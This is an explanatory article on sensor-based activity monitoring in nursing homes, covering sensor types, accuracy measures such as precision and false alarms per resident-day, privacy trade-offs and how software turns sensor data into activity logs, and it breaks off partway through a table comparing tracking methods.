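# Automated activity monitoring in nursing homes and what it means for residents' privacy

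## How residents are observed, by staff and by machine

Automated activity monitoring in nursing homes uses sensors and software to record what residents do and alert staff when something needs their attention. The sensors include cameras, radar units, microphones, wristbands and pressure strips under mattresses. The software turns their signals into statements such as "out of bed", "on the floor" or "awake most of the night". Homes buy these systems mainly to detect falls and reduce staff workload, especially at night. But a resident's room is also their home, and monitoring that helps staff reach them sooner after a fall may also reveal when they sleep, who visits and how often they use the toilet.

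### The residents

Nursing homes provide round-the-clock nursing. In July 2025 the United States had 14,742 certified nursing facilities with about 1.24 million residents, according to *A Look at Nursing Facility Characteristics in 2025* by the health policy research organisation KFF. The vast majority of residents are 65 or older, according to AARP's *Nursing Home Quality and Safety Dashboard*, and roughly half have dementia. Residents receive an average of about 3.85 hours of nursing care a day, so even if staff spent all of that time at the bedside, a resident would be without them for about 20 hours a day.

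LeadingAge New York's *Residential Care Community Resident Characteristics* (2024) defines assisted living as housing for people who cannot live independently but generally do not need skilled nursing. US statisticians classify it under "residential care communities". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted about a million residents in 31,415 of these communities in 2025. In the CDC's *Long-Term Care Providers and Services Users in the United States*, 45.6% of residents are 85 or older and 36.7% have a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease or another dementia. More than half need help with bathing and with walking, and 42.5% need help using the bathroom. Most communities employ aides, but only 41.8% reported employing at least one registered nurse, so the person who notices a change in a resident is often an aide.

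Memory care is the part of this sector that specialises in dementia, and its exits are usually locked. About one in nine communities serves only people with dementia, and another one in five has a separate unit or floor for them. These communities and units have about 243,000 beds, close to a fifth of the total.

### What staff write down

Care staff keep several records on each resident. After a fall, they write an incident report giving the time, the place, any injury and whether anybody saw it. Night staff note who was asleep at each round. Other staff record how much of a meal a resident ate, what the resident weighs, and how much help the resident needed to stand or walk. US nursing homes must also complete the Minimum Data Set, a federal assessment that covers all of these matters, when a resident is admitted and at least once a quarter after that.

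Agitation is harder to record. Researchers and clinicians often use the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, which the psychologist Jiska Cohen-Mansfield developed in the 1980s. The long version lists 29 behaviours, including pacing, hitting, screaming, hiding things and repeating questions. A carer who knows the resident rates how often each one occurred over the past two weeks, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times an hour), for a total between 29 and 203. The scale measures frequency, not severity, so a resident who asks the same question several times an hour scores 7 on that item, while one who hits somebody once a week scores 3. The total also doesn't show what time of day the behaviour occurred or what set it off, and it depends on what the carer saw and remembers.

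In *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, a review of 48 sensing studies, Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2025) describe traditional clinical assessments as infrequent, inconsistent snapshots that often miss subtle changes. The daily notes also have gaps.

Many events have no witness. When CDC asked managers how many of their current residents had fallen in the past 90 days, including falls that nobody saw, managers reported falls for 22.8% of residents. But a manager can count an unseen fall only if somebody found the resident on the floor or the resident mentioned it, and a person with dementia may get up again and forget. About one community in eight gave no figure. The question also counted residents who fell rather than falls, so the number of falls is unknown.

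Nursing homes are also short of staff. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (LTCCC, 2026), an advocacy group that analyses federal payroll data, calculated that the average US nursing home ran 24% below its expected staffing in the last quarter of 2025. In Japan, 溝川 (2026) reported in *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* that 64.0% of the special nursing homes surveyed were short of staff, by 5.5 people on average. Neither figure covers the night shift separately, when homes usually have the fewest people on duty and a carer may look into each room only every hour or two.

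Recording observations also takes time. Carers at one Beijing home spent nearly 30% of their time filling in paper records before the operator gave them handheld terminals, according to Economic Information Daily's *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系* (2026). Paper is still in use elsewhere. In the US, 45.3% of assisted living communities told the CDC that they do not use electronic health records. Typing is faster than handwriting, but staff still have to notice an event before they can record it.

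### CareMedia

In the early 2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh started CareMedia, a project to fill these gaps with continuous recording. The public was worried about neglect at the time. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that one nursing home in five had deficiencies that caused residents actual harm or put them in immediate jeopardy, and that inspectors understated the problem. CareMedia had a more clinical purpose than the bedroom cameras some families wanted for catching abuse. It was meant to give doctors and nurses a searchable record of how a resident behaved, what came before an outburst or a fall, and whether a treatment helped.

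According to the project's grant abstract, reproduced in the database Grantome, the team planned to begin with disruptive vocalisation, which appears across dementia rating scales, and then move on to falls, physical aggression and the daily rhythm of activity. One aim was to support federal rules that require nursing homes to manage difficult behaviour with more than sedating drugs. *Automated analysis of nursing home observations* (Hauptmann, Gao and colleagues, 2004) describes the software's basic tasks as following people through the video, helping to label their identities, and characterising selected activities.

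The team then recorded 15 of the 16 residents of a dementia unit around the clock for 25 days, with permission from their legal representatives. Cameras and microphones covered only shared spaces. In that time a single camera produces 600 hours of footage, far more than a clinician could watch. Every two weeks, a research associate and the unit's carers filled in standard ratings of the residents' health and psychiatric symptoms so that the researchers could compare the computer's findings with people's observations.

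Human coders would mark events of interest in the footage, such as a fall, a punch or a kick, and the researchers would use those marks to train algorithms to find similar events. As the algorithms improved, people would need to code only the scenes that are difficult even for human eyes. The researchers conceded that they had not reached that stage. Coding was laborious, and the algorithms needed much more material from real homes. People still score monitoring systems against human judgements like these, known as reference labels.

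One home withdrew from the planned research after a resident with cognitive impairment wandered into an unlocked bathroom and drowned in a whirlpool bath. CareMedia's designers had chosen to monitor only shared spaces, so the cameras would not have filmed the drowning, though one in the hallway might have shown the resident going in. Many products now on sale are installed in residents' own rooms, which CareMedia did not monitor.

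### Alarms, logs and trends

Vendors tend to sell "monitoring" as one thing. It is really three products, and a home can want one of them without the others.

An alarm concerns a single event and has to reach a carer quickly, because an alert that arrives an hour late is of little use. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026) describes a pilot in six English homes, where sensors in residents' rooms detect sounds such as choking or coughing at night and alert staff on a handheld device.

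A log is a running record of a resident's ordinary activity: when they got up, ate, walked about or went to the bathroom. *Exploring the use of falls technology roundtable report* (Health Innovation Network, 2025) gives the example of Andi, a hub made by 2iC-Care that staff place in a resident's room to register door openings, use of lights and bathroom visits. A log need not interrupt anybody, and its typical errors are also less disruptive. If the software counts a carer's trip to the bathroom as the resident's, nobody comes to harm that night, but the care plan may be based on a wrong count.

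Staff use trends to compare a resident's current data with data from weeks or months earlier, hoping to spot worse sleep or slower walking before a crisis. Ally Cares, a British company, says in techUK's *Ally Cares intelligent care after dark case study* that staff review sleep and movement trends at handover and use the data in decisions about medication and fall prevention. In trend data, a moved sensor or a new night routine on the corridor can look like a change in the resident.

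The same wall-mounted device may supply all three, so evidence about one is easily misapplied to another. A device that detects falls well may be useless for spotting slow decline. The effects on privacy also differ, because an alarm can work on data that the system deletes within minutes, whereas a trend requires months of stored data.

### Who uses these systems in 2026

Japan has the most informative official count, in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). Between September and November 2025, 47.2% of residential and overnight services had monitoring devices, up from 30.0% in fiscal 2022. Nearly all adopters still used the devices, and most used them almost every day, but only 32.9% had enough to monitor every resident individually. The average device cost about ¥250,000, and 40% of current users said a subsidy had prompted the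 purchase.

In the Japanese survey, about 40% of homes using the equipment had replaced scheduled night rounds with visits based on the resident's condition, and 36% had cut the frequency of rounds. Only 3.3% had reduced the number of night staff. Roughly a third of the services the ministry contacted replied, so homes interested in technology may be over-represented.

*Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) reports that 43% of providers in England were using "monitoring equipment with sensors" in February and March 2025. That figure includes home care as well as care homes. Of the 1,085 providers that answered, 57% delivered care in people's own homes and only a third were residential. Set-up cost was the barrier they named most often. According to its vendor, Ally Cares alone is in more than 6,000 bedrooms. Care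 providers at the Health Innovation Network's roundtable agreed that such tools detect and prevent falls, but most of the supporting data were anecdotal because many homes had been piloting the technology for only a short time.

US figures cover older equipment. Among the assisted living communities with memory care that answered the CDC's questions, more than nine in ten have door alarms, just over half have security cameras in common areas, and a third give personal monitoring devices to residents who wander. The figures don't show how many use software to interpret the signals. The *Economic Information Daily* article describes a home in Shenzhen, China, with radar and bed sensors. It also covers Aixun, a Hangzhou supplier that says its platform has served more than 3,000 institutions. Aixun's marketing director acknowledges that some devices raise frequent false alarms and add to carers'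 work.

There is comparatively little research on institutions. Of the 48 studies that Kadem and colleagues reviewed, 15 took place only in institutions and 11 in both institutions and private homes.

### How to measure accuracy

Whether false alarms are "frequent" depends on how one counts, and studies in this field count in several ways. An invented example makes the differences plain. Suppose a home monitors 40 residents for 10 days and collects 1,000 short video clips of movement. Human reviewers find a real fall in 10 of them. The software's results look like this:

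| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fall | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No fall | 40 | 950 | 990 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real events that the system detects, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-events for which it correctly raises no alarm, here 950 of 990, or 96%. *Precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that correspond to a real event. It is much lower, at 8 of 48, or 17%, so a carer who responds to an alarm will find that nobody has fallen five times out of six.

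Falls are rare, which lowers precision. On a staged collection of 500 falls and 500 other clips, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would produce 400 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, raising precision to 95%. Accuracy, the share of all clips that the system gets right, is an even worse guide, because a system that never raised an alarm would be right on 99% of the original 1,000 clips.

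*False alarms per resident-day* indicates how much work false alarms cause. If a home monitors 40 residents for 10 days, that makes 400 resident-days, so 40 false alarms in that time come to 0.1 per resident-day, or four a day across the home.

The last common measure is *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most systems give each clip a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a score becomes an alarm. AUROC doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a random event scores higher than a random non-event, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example contains 9,900 possible pairs of one fall and one non-fall. If the fall has the higher score in 9,405 of them, AUROC is 0.95. If the manager then lowers the threshold to catch a ninth fall, and false alarms rise from 40 to 150, AUROC is still 0.95, but precision drops to 6%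 and staff face fifteen false alarms a day. A system can therefore have a high AUROC and still produce more false alarms than night staff would tolerate.

Sensitivity, specificity and precision also apply to each type of activity in a log. For meals, sensitivity is the share of the meals a resident ate that the software recorded, and precision is the share of the recorded meals that took place.

All of these measures depend on the reference labels. If researchers take the labels from incident reports, they will record a fall that nobody saw as no fall. They will then count a correct detection of that fall as a false alarm, and they won't count a failure to detect it as an error.

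## Choosing the sensors

The choice of sensor limits which events a system can detect, because software cannot recover an event that the sensor never recorded. A strip under a mattress cannot detect a fall in the corridor, nor can a camera in the lounge detect a restless night. Sensors also differ in how they fail in a lived-in room and in how much a stranger could learn from their raw data.

### Cameras that record colour, depth or heat

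A colour camera records visible light. It distinguishes more activities than any other sensor in this section, because the picture shows whether a hand is holding a spoon or a toothbrush, and whether the person helping is a carer or another resident. But a wardrobe door, a carer's back or a duvet can hide the event, and at night the camera needs an infrared lamp. The raw video shows faces, nakedness, visitors and letters on the bedside table. It may also contain medical information that nobody in the room could see. Kadem and colleagues describe software that measures heart rate and breathing from slight colour changes in the skin. Software can blur people or reduce them to stick figures, but only after the camera has captured the detail.

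A depth camera records the distance to each point in view. Many use time of flight, which means they send out infrared light and measure how long the reflection takes to come back. The light covers the distance twice, so d = ct/2, where d is the distance, c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. Light reflected from a bed 3 metres away returns after 20 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth of a second changes the measured distance by 15 cm. Light that reaches the bed by way of a mirror travels further, so a second bed appears behind the mirror in the depth image.

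Depth cameras supply their own light, so they work in the dark. They distinguish well between lying, sitting, standing and walking, since these differ in height and outline. They do worse with activities that depend on a small object, such as taking a pill. Raw depth images have no colour and rarely show a recognisable face, though someone who knows the residents may still recognise them. Cheung, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *A Night-Time Monitoring System (eNightLog) to Prevent Elderly Wandering in Hostels*, acknowledge that people could be roughly identified from the height and body size of their silhouettes. Three people refused to join the study because of privacy concerns.

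A thermal array measures the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. In the cheapest arrays, a person appears as a warm blob a few pixels across, which is enough to show whether they are upright or lying down but not what they are doing with their hands. Blankets hide body heat, and a mattress stays warm after its occupant has left. When Cheung and colleagues compared published laboratory results for detecting events at the bedside, a thermal array with an ultrasonic sensor had a sensitivity of 71.4%, compared with 90.4% for a pressure mat.

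How well a thermal camera protects privacy depends on how sharp its image is, so a buyer should ask to see the image. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) warns that people and their activities are identifiable in thermal video without further processing. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swiss hospital trial that used a small thermal camera to check for falls, and describes the camera's silhouettes as non-identifiable.

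### Fifteen months of depth images

For *Longitudinal Data Acquisition for AI Services in Long-Term Care Facilities for Older Adults*, Paul, Kock and colleagues (2025) put depth sensors in the single rooms of 45 residents in three German nursing homes. Most earlier systems had been trained on data from younger adults in laboratories, and the team wanted data from everyday life. Each sensor box hung about two metres up, near a corner, and recorded ten images a second around the clock. Over 15 months the team collected 58,037 hours of data.

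That total works out at only about 54 days per resident. The boxes sent their images over the homes' own Wi-Fi, which staff, residents and guests were also using and which could carry only two to ten streams at once, so the team rotated recording among the rooms. Every box also lost at least ten minutes of data each hour, and more when the network was busy.

The images that did arrive had other faults. Some stretches were a single frame repeated. Windows and mirrors produced false shapes, especially when the curtains were open, as they were for most of the day. Feet were hard to make out even in small rooms, which is a problem for a project that hopes to study how people walk. In larger rooms, the bed was so far from the sensor that the software classed the room as empty when a resident was lying still in bed.

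When the team ran its sorting software on a fifth of the recordings, only 33% of that fifth was usable, and the rest was empty or frozen. The unusable share isn't a failure rate, because a room really is empty while its resident is at lunch. But the "empty" recordings also include people asleep in distant beds, so the system was weak where residents spend the night. The sorting software was right 93% of the time on about 23 hours of labelled images, but 17 of those hours were empty, so labelling everything "empty" would have scored about 75%.

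Before buying anything, a manager could find several of these faults by recording one room for a day, with the curtains open and somebody lying still in the bed, and counting how many minutes of the recording reach the server.

Placing the sensor above the bed avoids some of these problems. Cheung and colleagues hid a time-of-flight sensor and a radar in the ceiling over each of 17 beds in a dementia home, some in rooms shared by two or four residents. The software set a virtual boundary around each bed and used the radar to check for breathing, which confirmed that someone was there. Over three months, the system detected all 1,381 bed exits and raised three false alarms.

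Those are remarkable results for occupied rooms, but the reference labels came from silhouettes produced by the same depth sensor at one image a second. If a wheelchair or a roommate blocked the sensor's view of an exit, the people labelling the images could have missed it too. The 26 residents also had no physical disabilities and kept to a strict timetable, with lights out at 10 p.m. Even so, quilts and blankets interfered with the system, parked wheelchairs could cause errors, and the sensor needed at least 2.2 metres of clearance above the bed.

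### Radar

Millimetre-wave radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and measures the echoes. The waves pass through clothing and curtains, and the radar works in the dark. Software can use the echoes to work out distance, speed and, if the device has several antennas, direction.

Two objects in the same direction produce separate echoes only if their distances from the radar differ by at least c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency range the radar uses. With 4 GHz of bandwidth, the minimum difference is 3.75 cm, much less than the thickness of a person's chest. With 500 MHz, it is 30 cm, so the echo from a person lying beside a bed can merge with the echo from the bed frame. A product labeled only "60 GHz radar" could have either bandwidth.

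The radar measures speed from the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the object is moving towards or away from the radar. The shift is 2v/λ, where v is the speed and λ the wavelength. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 mm, so a person approaching at 1 metre per second shifts the echo by 400 Hz. Swinging arms and legs add their own shifts, which helps software recognise walking. Sitting down heavily is harder to distinguish from falling, because both are quick downward movements.

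After a fall, most of this information disappears. If the person lies still, the main movement left is breathing, and a chest rising at 5 mm per second shifts the echo by only 2 Hz. Furniture causes no shift, so a person lying still is easily mistaken for it.

*Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (Trinh, Thai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a radar with 500 MHz of bandwidth detects a person lying still on the floor. Seven people lay at five places in a furnished room in a long-term care facility, while the radar recorded them from one of two walls. On average, the manufacturer's method detected the person in 82.3% of frames and the researchers' own method in 91.6%, but for one person in one spot the figures were 27% and 40%. A missed frame is harmless when ten arrive every second and the alarm depends on many of them, but a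 blind spot beside the armchair is more serious because a resident may fall there.

*The effectiveness of a fall detection device in older nursing home residents* (Can, Tufan and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a commercial radar in an Istanbul nursing home. For three months, 13 residents had the device in their private rooms and 13 others on the same floor did not. The radar detected a quick change in height, then analysed the echoes for about 40 seconds before confirming a fall. One monitored resident fell, the alarm went off and staff responded promptly. Staff learned of two falls in the other group only afterwards.

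One fall is far too few to estimate sensitivity. The false alarms are more informative. Residents set off the device by stretching their legs out of bed, cleaners set it off twice, and a moving curtain set it off once. The researchers separately counted alarms from residents who bent down to pick something up or to pray. They report 0.22 false alarms a day, which must cover all 13 rooms together, because no resident had more than six. That comes to about 0.02 per resident-day, or roughly 20 false alarms for one real fall. Lahr and colleagues put false alarms from radar in nursing homes at "above 50%". That figure seems to come from this study, but there 53.8% of residents had a false alarm, which is different from the share of alarms that were false.

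Raw radar data is a pattern of distances and speeds in which nobody is recognisable at a glance, so Lahr and colleagues prefer radar to video. But software can extract more from the data than a person can see. *HOMER* (2026), a paper on estimating people's poses from radar, notes that earlier systems identified people by their walk and recovered the poses of several people at once, in some cases through walls. Most of that work took place in easier conditions than a home offers, but a radar that reaches through a partition could still record a neighbour who never agreed to it.

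### Beds, floors and doors

Many under-mattress sensors use piezoelectric material, which produces a voltage when the force on it changes. A motionless weight soon stops producing a signal, so the software has to detect the small movements of breathing and heartbeat. According to Lahr and colleagues, these sensors distinguish lying from sitting and can estimate sleep stages, though less accurately than a sleep laboratory. On one geriatric ward, they performed well at detecting attempts to leave the bed, but with 32% false alarms.

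Once a resident gets up, a bed sensor gives the same signal whether they are in the armchair or on the floor. The sensor strip can also slide out of place, and a visitor who sits on the bed can register as the resident. The raw data contains no images, but months of it show bedtimes, bad nights, breathing and perhaps the nights when two people shared the bed.

A floor mat is simpler. The one in Eichenbrenner and colleagues' trial measured 110 by 70 cm and responded to a weight of about 10 kg. A resident who gets out on the other side of the bed misses it, and a carer who steps on it sets it off. The mat is about a centimetre thick, so people may trip on it or avoid it. The ceiling radar in the same trial covered the front and both sides of the bed. The mat produced 12.3 warnings per patient-day and the radar 9.8, although some of the extra warnings may have been real exits. A mat records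 only a list of times, so its data would reveal less to a thief than data from most other sensors. However, it is easier to notice than most sensors, and Lahr and colleagues point out that visible devices can stigmatise the people they monitor.

Passive infrared sensors, the kind in burglar alarms, respond when a warm body moves across their field of view. They don't detect a person who sits still, and a heater or a patch of sunlight can trigger them. A door contact uses a magnet and a switch to detect whether a door is open. Together they can record that somebody entered the bathroom at 3:10 a.m. and moved about. They can't identify the person or distinguish washing from using the toilet, but a month of these records can show a resident's bowel and bladder habits fairly well.

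### Microphones and vibration sensors

A microphone can pick up coughing, choking, shouting and calls for help without a clear view of the resident. It may miss a quiet fall onto carpet, and a television or a roommate's cough can set off a false alarm. The raw recording also contains speech, including conversations with family, doctors and staff.

The German sensor boxes contained microphones, but Paul and colleagues switched them off permanently. Many residents spoke little, so the recordings would have consisted mostly of nurses' voices. Residents also worried that visitors and outside service providers would talk to them less. A device can instead record only how loud a room is, which leaves out the words but makes a shout harder to distinguish from a slammed door.

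Vibration sensors measure the movement of floors and other surfaces. *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* (Lee, Weakley and colleagues, 2026) reports that filling a medicine box, turning on a shower and sitting down on a couch produced visibly different signals in a test apartment. The researchers then put the sensors in the home of an 84-year-old woman with dementia, with notes beside them asking her not to unplug them. She unplugged them anyway, and later couldn't remember doing so.

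### Wearables and location tags

Most wearables contain an accelerometer, which measures acceleration relative to free fall and so registers both movement and tilt. Some also measure pulse, or changes in skin conductance that may accompany stress. Unlike a wall-mounted sensor, a wearable goes wherever the resident goes and shows whose movement it has recorded. Kadem and colleagues cite research on older adults in which ankle sensors counted slow walkers' steps much more accurately than wrist sensors did. Neither position gives much information about why a person is moving, so brushing teeth and stirring tea may look alike.

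*Multidimensional assessment of challenging behaviors in advanced stages of dementia* (Teipel, Heine et al., 2017) reports a test of sensor bracelets on 17 residents with moderate to very severe dementia in two German care units. For four weeks, residents wore one bracelet on the wrist and one on the ankle by day, and one on the ankle at night. Sensor data were complete for 71% of the observed time in one unit and 75% in the other.

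No resident rejected the bracelets outright, and many showed them to their families. Up to four of the 17 were willing to wear them at some times of day but not at others. On a few days staff needed five to ten attempts to put a bracelet on, and nurses sometimes had to search for one that a resident had taken off. The wearing records list 32 removals by residents, 32 occasions when staff forgot to start the recording, 22 when they charged the bracelet or downloaded its data too late, and 19 when somebody put it on upside down.

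The residents caused fewer of the gaps in the data than the daily routine did. The bracelets needed charging every 12 hours. Staff had received extensive training, and the researchers aimed to check each recording within a day. A home without that support would probably lose more data. The raw signals show when a person slept, paced or sat idle, wherever they were.

Location tags record where a person is, not what they are doing. A passive radio-frequency tag has no battery and is powered by a nearby reader, which picks up its number. Tags can tell two roommates apart or show that a resident has passed through an exit. They fail when the tagged clothing is in the laundry or someone else is wearing it. In the laboratory results that Cheung and colleagues compared, tags had a sensitivity of 93.8% for bedside events but a specificity of only 90.8%, compared with 99.3% for a pressure mat. The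 raw data can also show who spends time near whom, which residents may consider more private than their step count.

### A shared bedroom with a bathroom

Suppose two women share a bedroom with an en-suite bathroom and a curtain between the beds. One gets up several times a night and often falls. The other sleeps soundly and doesn't need monitoring. The home wants to know when the first woman gets up, and whether she is in trouble in the bedroom or the bathroom.

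Nursing homes normally keep cameras out of bathrooms because residents undress there, even though some falls happen in bathrooms. In Eichenbrenner and colleagues' trial, radar covered all of every patient room except the bathroom, and 5 of the 49 recorded falls happened in bathrooms. In a study of several nursing homes cited by Can and colleagues, about three quarters of falls happened in residents' rooms and bathrooms.

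The home could consider four sets of sensors:

| Sensors | Bedroom | Bathroom | Intrusion | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed strip, bathroom door contact and infrared motion sensor | Exits from her bed, but no falls | Somebody's entry and latest movement | Her sleep, and toilet times for both women | One strip and two small sensors |
| Radar in both rooms | Both beds and most of the floor | Falls, apart from any blind spots | Movement of both women and their visitors, without pictures | Two units in the bedroom, as in the Swiss trial, and at least one in the bathroom |
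| Depth sensor above each bed | Bed exits, unless the curtain or a wheelchair is in the way | None | Silhouettes of both women | One unit per bed |
| Wristband | Her movements while she wears it | The same, if it is waterproof | Her movements all day, everywhere | One band, a charger and staff time every day |

Prices are harder to compare. Lahr and colleagues say that sensor systems can cost more than $1,000 a year, but that figure and the Japanese average for all monitoring devices are too general to price any single row of the table. Kadem and colleagues rate wearables as more expensive than room sensors, but a single wristband may well cost less than three radar units. The home will need quotations that include installation, network upgrades and staff time.

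With the first set, the strip shows that the woman has left her bed, and the door and motion sensors show that somebody has gone into the bathroom. The software could then alert staff if nothing moves there for 15 minutes. But if she falls as soon as she goes in and lies still, she waits 15 minutes for help. If she is only sitting still on the toilet, a carer walks in on her. A shorter limit would bring help sooner after a fall, but carers would walk in on her more often. The software may also mistake her roommate for her if the roommate goes into the bathroom while she is standing at the window. A strip under the roommate's bed would prevent most of these mix-ups, but the home would then be monitoring the sleep of a woman who doesn't need it.

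Radar in the bathroom could detect a fall directly, without taking pictures. However, tiles, mirrors and metal rails produce strong echoes, and the person who most needs help may be lying still, which is when radar is least reliable. Designs such as *P2MFDS* (2025), which is meant for older people's bathrooms, combine several kinds of sensor to try to solve these problems.

For this room, the first set is a sensible start because it covers the night-time trip to the toilet, which is the riskiest moment, and collects little about the roommate. Its main weakness is the wait for help after a fall. The home could shorten that wait with a bathroom radar, but staff should first test that the radar detects them when they lie still beside the toilet, in the shower and behind the door.

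## Turning sensor signals into a log of daily activities

A sensor produces voltages, echoes or images, but a carer reading a log needs statements such as "ate breakfast in her armchair, 7:45 to 8:01". Activity recognition software produces these statements by assigning sensor data to named activities or events. Cameras are the best example because they need the longest chain of processing. Suppose a camera that records colour and depth covers a single room, where a resident gets out of bed, walks to her armchair and eats breakfast from a tray.

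### From image to log entry

A typical camera system builds the entry in six steps:

| Step | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect people | One image | A box around each person, with a confidence score | Misses her under the duvet, or draws a box around a coat on a hook |
| Estimate pose | The part of the image inside a box | The positions of her joints, which form a stick figure | Misplaces her knees because the tray hides them |
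| Track | Boxes and stick figures from successive images | One numbered track that follows her from bed to chair | Swaps her track with that of the carer who brings the tray |
| Classify short windows | A few seconds of one track | A probability for each activity, such as 70% eating, 25% sitting, 5% walking | Labels wiping her mouth as eating |
| Smooth the sequence | The labels of all the windows, in order | Unbroken stretches of walking, sitting and eating | Deletes a short activity that did happen |
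| Write the entry | The stretches, with times and a name | "Ate breakfast in her armchair, 7:45 to 8:01" | Records one breakfast as three meals, or under the wrong name |

An error in an early step usually carries through to the final log. If each of the first four steps is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 81% of the windows reach the smoothing step with the right label.

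Pose estimation simplifies classification because it replaces thousands of pixels with a few dozen numbers. Hip and knee angles distinguish sitting from standing, and a wrist that keeps returning to the mouth suggests eating. But pose estimation doesn't capture objects such as spoons, so eating and repeatedly touching one's face can look much the same.

The fourth step is normally supervised classification. People watch recordings and label the activity in each window, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches their labels as often as possible. Developers have to choose the list of activities in advance, and the model gives every window a label from that list. If knitting isn't on the list, the model may record it as eating.

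A model trained to recognise eating using data from young volunteers who eat quickly may fail on a resident who pauses for a minute between mouthfuls, or whose carer holds the spoon. If windows of sensor data from the same person appear in both the training data and the test data, the test score will overstate how well the model works on new people. A fair test of a product meant for new residents uses only people whose data was not used in training.

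Software can also build on these activities to recognise interactions between people. *Multimodal Detection of Human Interaction Events in a Nursing Home Environment*, by Chen, Malkin and Yang, describes a four-level hierarchy that the researchers drew up after watching 80 hours of video, recorded over ten days in a nursing home corridor. The lowest level covers people and their attributes, such as location and speed. The second covers individual activities (walking, sitting and standing), the third covers comparisons between two people, such as the distance between them, and the fourth covers interactions, such as a conversation or help with walking. The researchers wanted to produce automatic reports for doctors, who might see their patients only briefly once a week.

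### Smoothing the sequence

A classifier that processes data in ten-second windows produces a sequence of labels with brief, abrupt changes. If it labels five successive windows *eating, eating, sitting, eating, eating*, either the resident paused for ten seconds or the third label is wrong.

A hidden Markov model weighs up the two explanations. It treats the true activity as hidden and the classifier's labels as imperfect evidence of it. It needs two sets of probabilities: how likely a person is to continue or change activity from one window to the next, and how likely the classifier is to give each label during each activity. To keep the sum small, assume that:

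- the only activities are eating and sitting without eating, and both are equally likely at the start;
- the resident continues the same activity with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1;
- the classifier's label is right with probability 0.8 and wrong with probability 0.2.

If she ate throughout, she continued the same activity four times, and the classifier was right four times and wrong once. The probability of that sequence together with those labels is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.0269. If she paused in the third window, she continued twice and switched twice, and the classifier was right all five times. That gives 0.5 × 0.9² × 0.1² × 0.8⁵, or about 0.0013. Eating throughout is about 20 times as likely, so the software changes the third label to "eating".

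For a pause of *k* windows, the ratio between the two explanations is (0.9/0.1)² × (0.2/0.8)ᵏ, which equals 81/4ᵏ. This ratio stays above 1 for up to three windows and drops to 0.32 at four, so only pauses of at least 40 seconds appear in the log.

The probability of 0.9 also implies that an activity lasts ten windows on average, or 100 seconds, which is far too short for breakfast. Raising it to 0.99 gives a more plausible average of about 17 minutes, but then a pause has to last 70 seconds to appear in the log. A resident could stand up, take a few steps and sit down again in less time than that, and the log would show one unbroken meal. Missing such a short event is tolerable in a log but dangerous in an alarm, so software that detects falls should not apply smoothing designed for meals.

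Five windows with two possible activities in each allow 32 sequences, which a computer can easily compare. A whole day has 8,640 windows and far too many sequences to list, so the Viterbi algorithm keeps, at each window, only the most likely sequence that ends in each activity.

Many newer systems use neural networks that combine classification with smoothing. These networks take in a longer stretch of data and learn from examples how long activities usually last and in what order they usually occur. They avoid the crude assumption of a single fixed probability of switching between activities, but they generally need more labelled data, which is scarce in care homes.

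### Whose breakfast was it?

The first five steps don't identify the resident by name. Tracking assigns her a number, which may change when she goes into a bathroom without a camera and comes out again. If a carer leaves the room just before she reappears, the software has to determine which of the two has returned. Otherwise, the home's log shows what happened in the room but not whether the resident did it.

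In a single room, the software can treat anyone alone there as the resident and leave out any time when two people are present. This method is simple and doesn't require identifying anyone, but it discards the meals at which a carer helps the resident, which may be the ones that matter most. It also fails when a confused neighbour wanders in, and it doesn't work in shared bedrooms or dining rooms.

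To keep a reliable record of each resident, the software has to tell people apart, for example by face, way of walking or a tag. This conflicts with making the data anonymous. Showing a resident only as a silhouette may prevent a stranger from recognising her, but the software still has to recognise her to write her log. To avoid mixing her up with other people, it may also need to identify her roommate, the staff and regular visitors, even though they don't need monitoring.

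A home can limit this by identifying people only at certain moments. For example, a sensor strip under a resident's mattress can detect someone getting out of bed. That person is probably the resident, so the software can attach her name to the track that starts there. But the name is only as reliable as the track, and tracks often break in busy rooms.

### The Carnegie Mellon tracking study

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon returned to the CareMedia recordings, made in the shared areas of a real nursing home, to see how well software could follow individuals. *Harry Potter's Marauder's Map* (Yu, Yang and Hauptmann, 2013) used a 6-minute, 17-second recording from 15 cameras that showed 13 residents and staff going about their day.

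The software started with every location where a person detector had found somebody. It linked detections that were close in time, within walking distance of each other and similar in clothing colour. Whenever a face recognition program identified somebody, the software labelled that detection and spread the label along the links to detections without a visible face. Each detection could belong to only one person. Finally, a Viterbi search chose the most plausible path for each track.

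The researchers compared it with two other methods. One estimated which parts of the floor were occupied by separating moving people from the background, then joined those places into paths. The other, a particle filter, followed each person separately by the colour of their clothes. A position counted as correct if it was within one metre of where human annotators had placed the person. The percentages below follow from the counts in the paper:

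| Method | Sensitivity | Precision | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor occupancy | 56% | 18% | 2,020 |
| Colour particle filter | 35% | 34% | 233 |
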